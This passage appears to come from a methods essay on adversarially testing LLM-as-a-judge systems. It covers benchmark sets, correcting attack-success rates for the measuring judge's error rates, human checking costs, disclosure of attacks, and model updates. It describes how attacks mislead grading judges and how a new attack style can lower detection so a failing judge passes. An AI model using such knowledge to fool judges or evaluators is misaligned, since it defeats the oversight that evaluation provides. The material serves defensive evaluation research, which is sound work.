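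The researchers also released two test sets. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests that judges assess most consistently, and using only these raised average accuracy to 70%. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one judge assessed correctly, for testing new judges. ReliableBench would make results easier to trust. But a test of grading judges that kept only the easy cases would leave out the essays and advice that give attackers the most room to mislead a judge.

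Narrow questions can make a measuring judge much more reliable. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on search agents, gave its judge four labels, a fixed decision tree and rules for the cases most easily confused. Two people and two other language models checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, and each agreed with 96% to 97% of them. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually underestimated the attack's influence. Testers should also keep the measuring judge's scores secret from attackers, as in *ADVERSA* (2026), where the attacking model sees only the target's replies. Otherwise the attackers may learn to fool the measuring judge instead of the judge under test.

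### Correcting for known errors

If testers know how often the measuring judge is wrong, they can allow for it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to estimate two rates. Applied to attacks on a judge, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the measuring judge detects, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the limit on the true success rate is $\alpha$, the matching limit on the reported rate is

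$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

Suppose the limit is 10%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%. Then $\alpha' = 0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 13.5\%$. A judge exactly at the limit would appear to fail 13.5% of the time.

Because the two rates are only estimates, the method subtracts a safety margin from this limit. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a judge, the margin is

$$1.645 \sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

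where $n_J$ is the number of attacks that the measuring judge assesses, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of successful and failed attacks with human labels. With 10,000 attacks, 100 labelled successes and 400 labelled failures, the margin is 1.8 points, so the reported rate must be below 11.7%. If the testers knew both error rates exactly, 12.9% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of power the "oracle gap", and more human labels narrow it.

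Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two rates to estimate the true success rate directly:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the measuring judge wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, a reported success rate of 30% is consistent with no real successes. In one example, about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% interval less than ten points wide. The same number of labels can give a narrower interval if labelling starts with about ten successes and ten failures, then adds more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

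Both corrections go stale when a new attack changes the measuring judge's error rates. Return to the example with a limit of 10%, and suppose that a new style of attack lowers TPR from 90% to 40%. If the attack really succeeds 15% of the time, the reported rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 10.25\%$$

This is below 11.7%, so the judge passes even though its true failure rate is well over the limit. With the old TPR, the reported rate would have been 17.75% and the judge would have failed. Lee and colleagues say their estimate stays unbiased when the test data differ from the labelled data. That holds if only the proportion of successes changes, but not if the measuring judge becomes worse at recognising them. Testers therefore need new human labels in every round, and separate ones for each new kind of attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand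 for any new attack or defence.

Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations become less precise when a judge rarely fails, as a robust judge should. When very few attacks succeed, people can check every reported success. With a false positive rate of 5%, 1,000 failed attacks would produce about 50 false reports of success. People should also check a random sample of the reported failures, because the measuring judge may be missing real successes.

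### Cost, disclosure and model turnover

Human checking is slow. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) required about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 cases, or 12 minutes each. At that speed, checking 50 reported successes takes 10 hours and checking 500 answers takes about 100. The labels aren't perfect either, since two groups of annotators initially agreed on 90.4% of cases. On the research reports in this set, the best language model was about as accurate as the average human annotator (94.7% and 94.5%), so a good measuring judge can do much of the routine checking when nobody is attacking it.

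Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that 50 prompts can be enough to show a large effect, and that smaller tests let researchers with little money take part. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. A test of that size could show that attack success against a frozen judge had risen from 10% to 60%, but not that it had risen from 10% to 13% against a maintained one. Testers with limited money could run frequent small rounds and a large one each year.

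Disclosure is a harder problem, because describing a defence and publishing the attacks that beat it could help real attackers. But a test that kept the defence secret would not measure how well the judge holds up once attackers learn about it. The testers can share details with attackers under a confidentiality agreement, publish success rates and budgets immediately, and release the attack texts only after the developer has had time to respond. An independent group should hold the hidden attacks used in later reruns, since those reruns would be meaningless if the developer had trained on the attacks.

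Models may change too quickly for a long test, so the frozen judge should be an open model whose weights the testers can store. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update commercial models without saying so, which makes results almost impossible to reproduce. To detect such updates in a commercial judge, testers can submit the same set of ordinary answers every week and look for unexplained changes in the scores.

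Developers may also replace a judge before a two-year test ends. In that case, the frozen judge only needs to stay robust while it is in use, which might be six months, and each replacement counts as a repair of the maintained judge. A new model can have weaknesses that its predecessor no longer had, so testers should rerun the old attacks before it is deployed.
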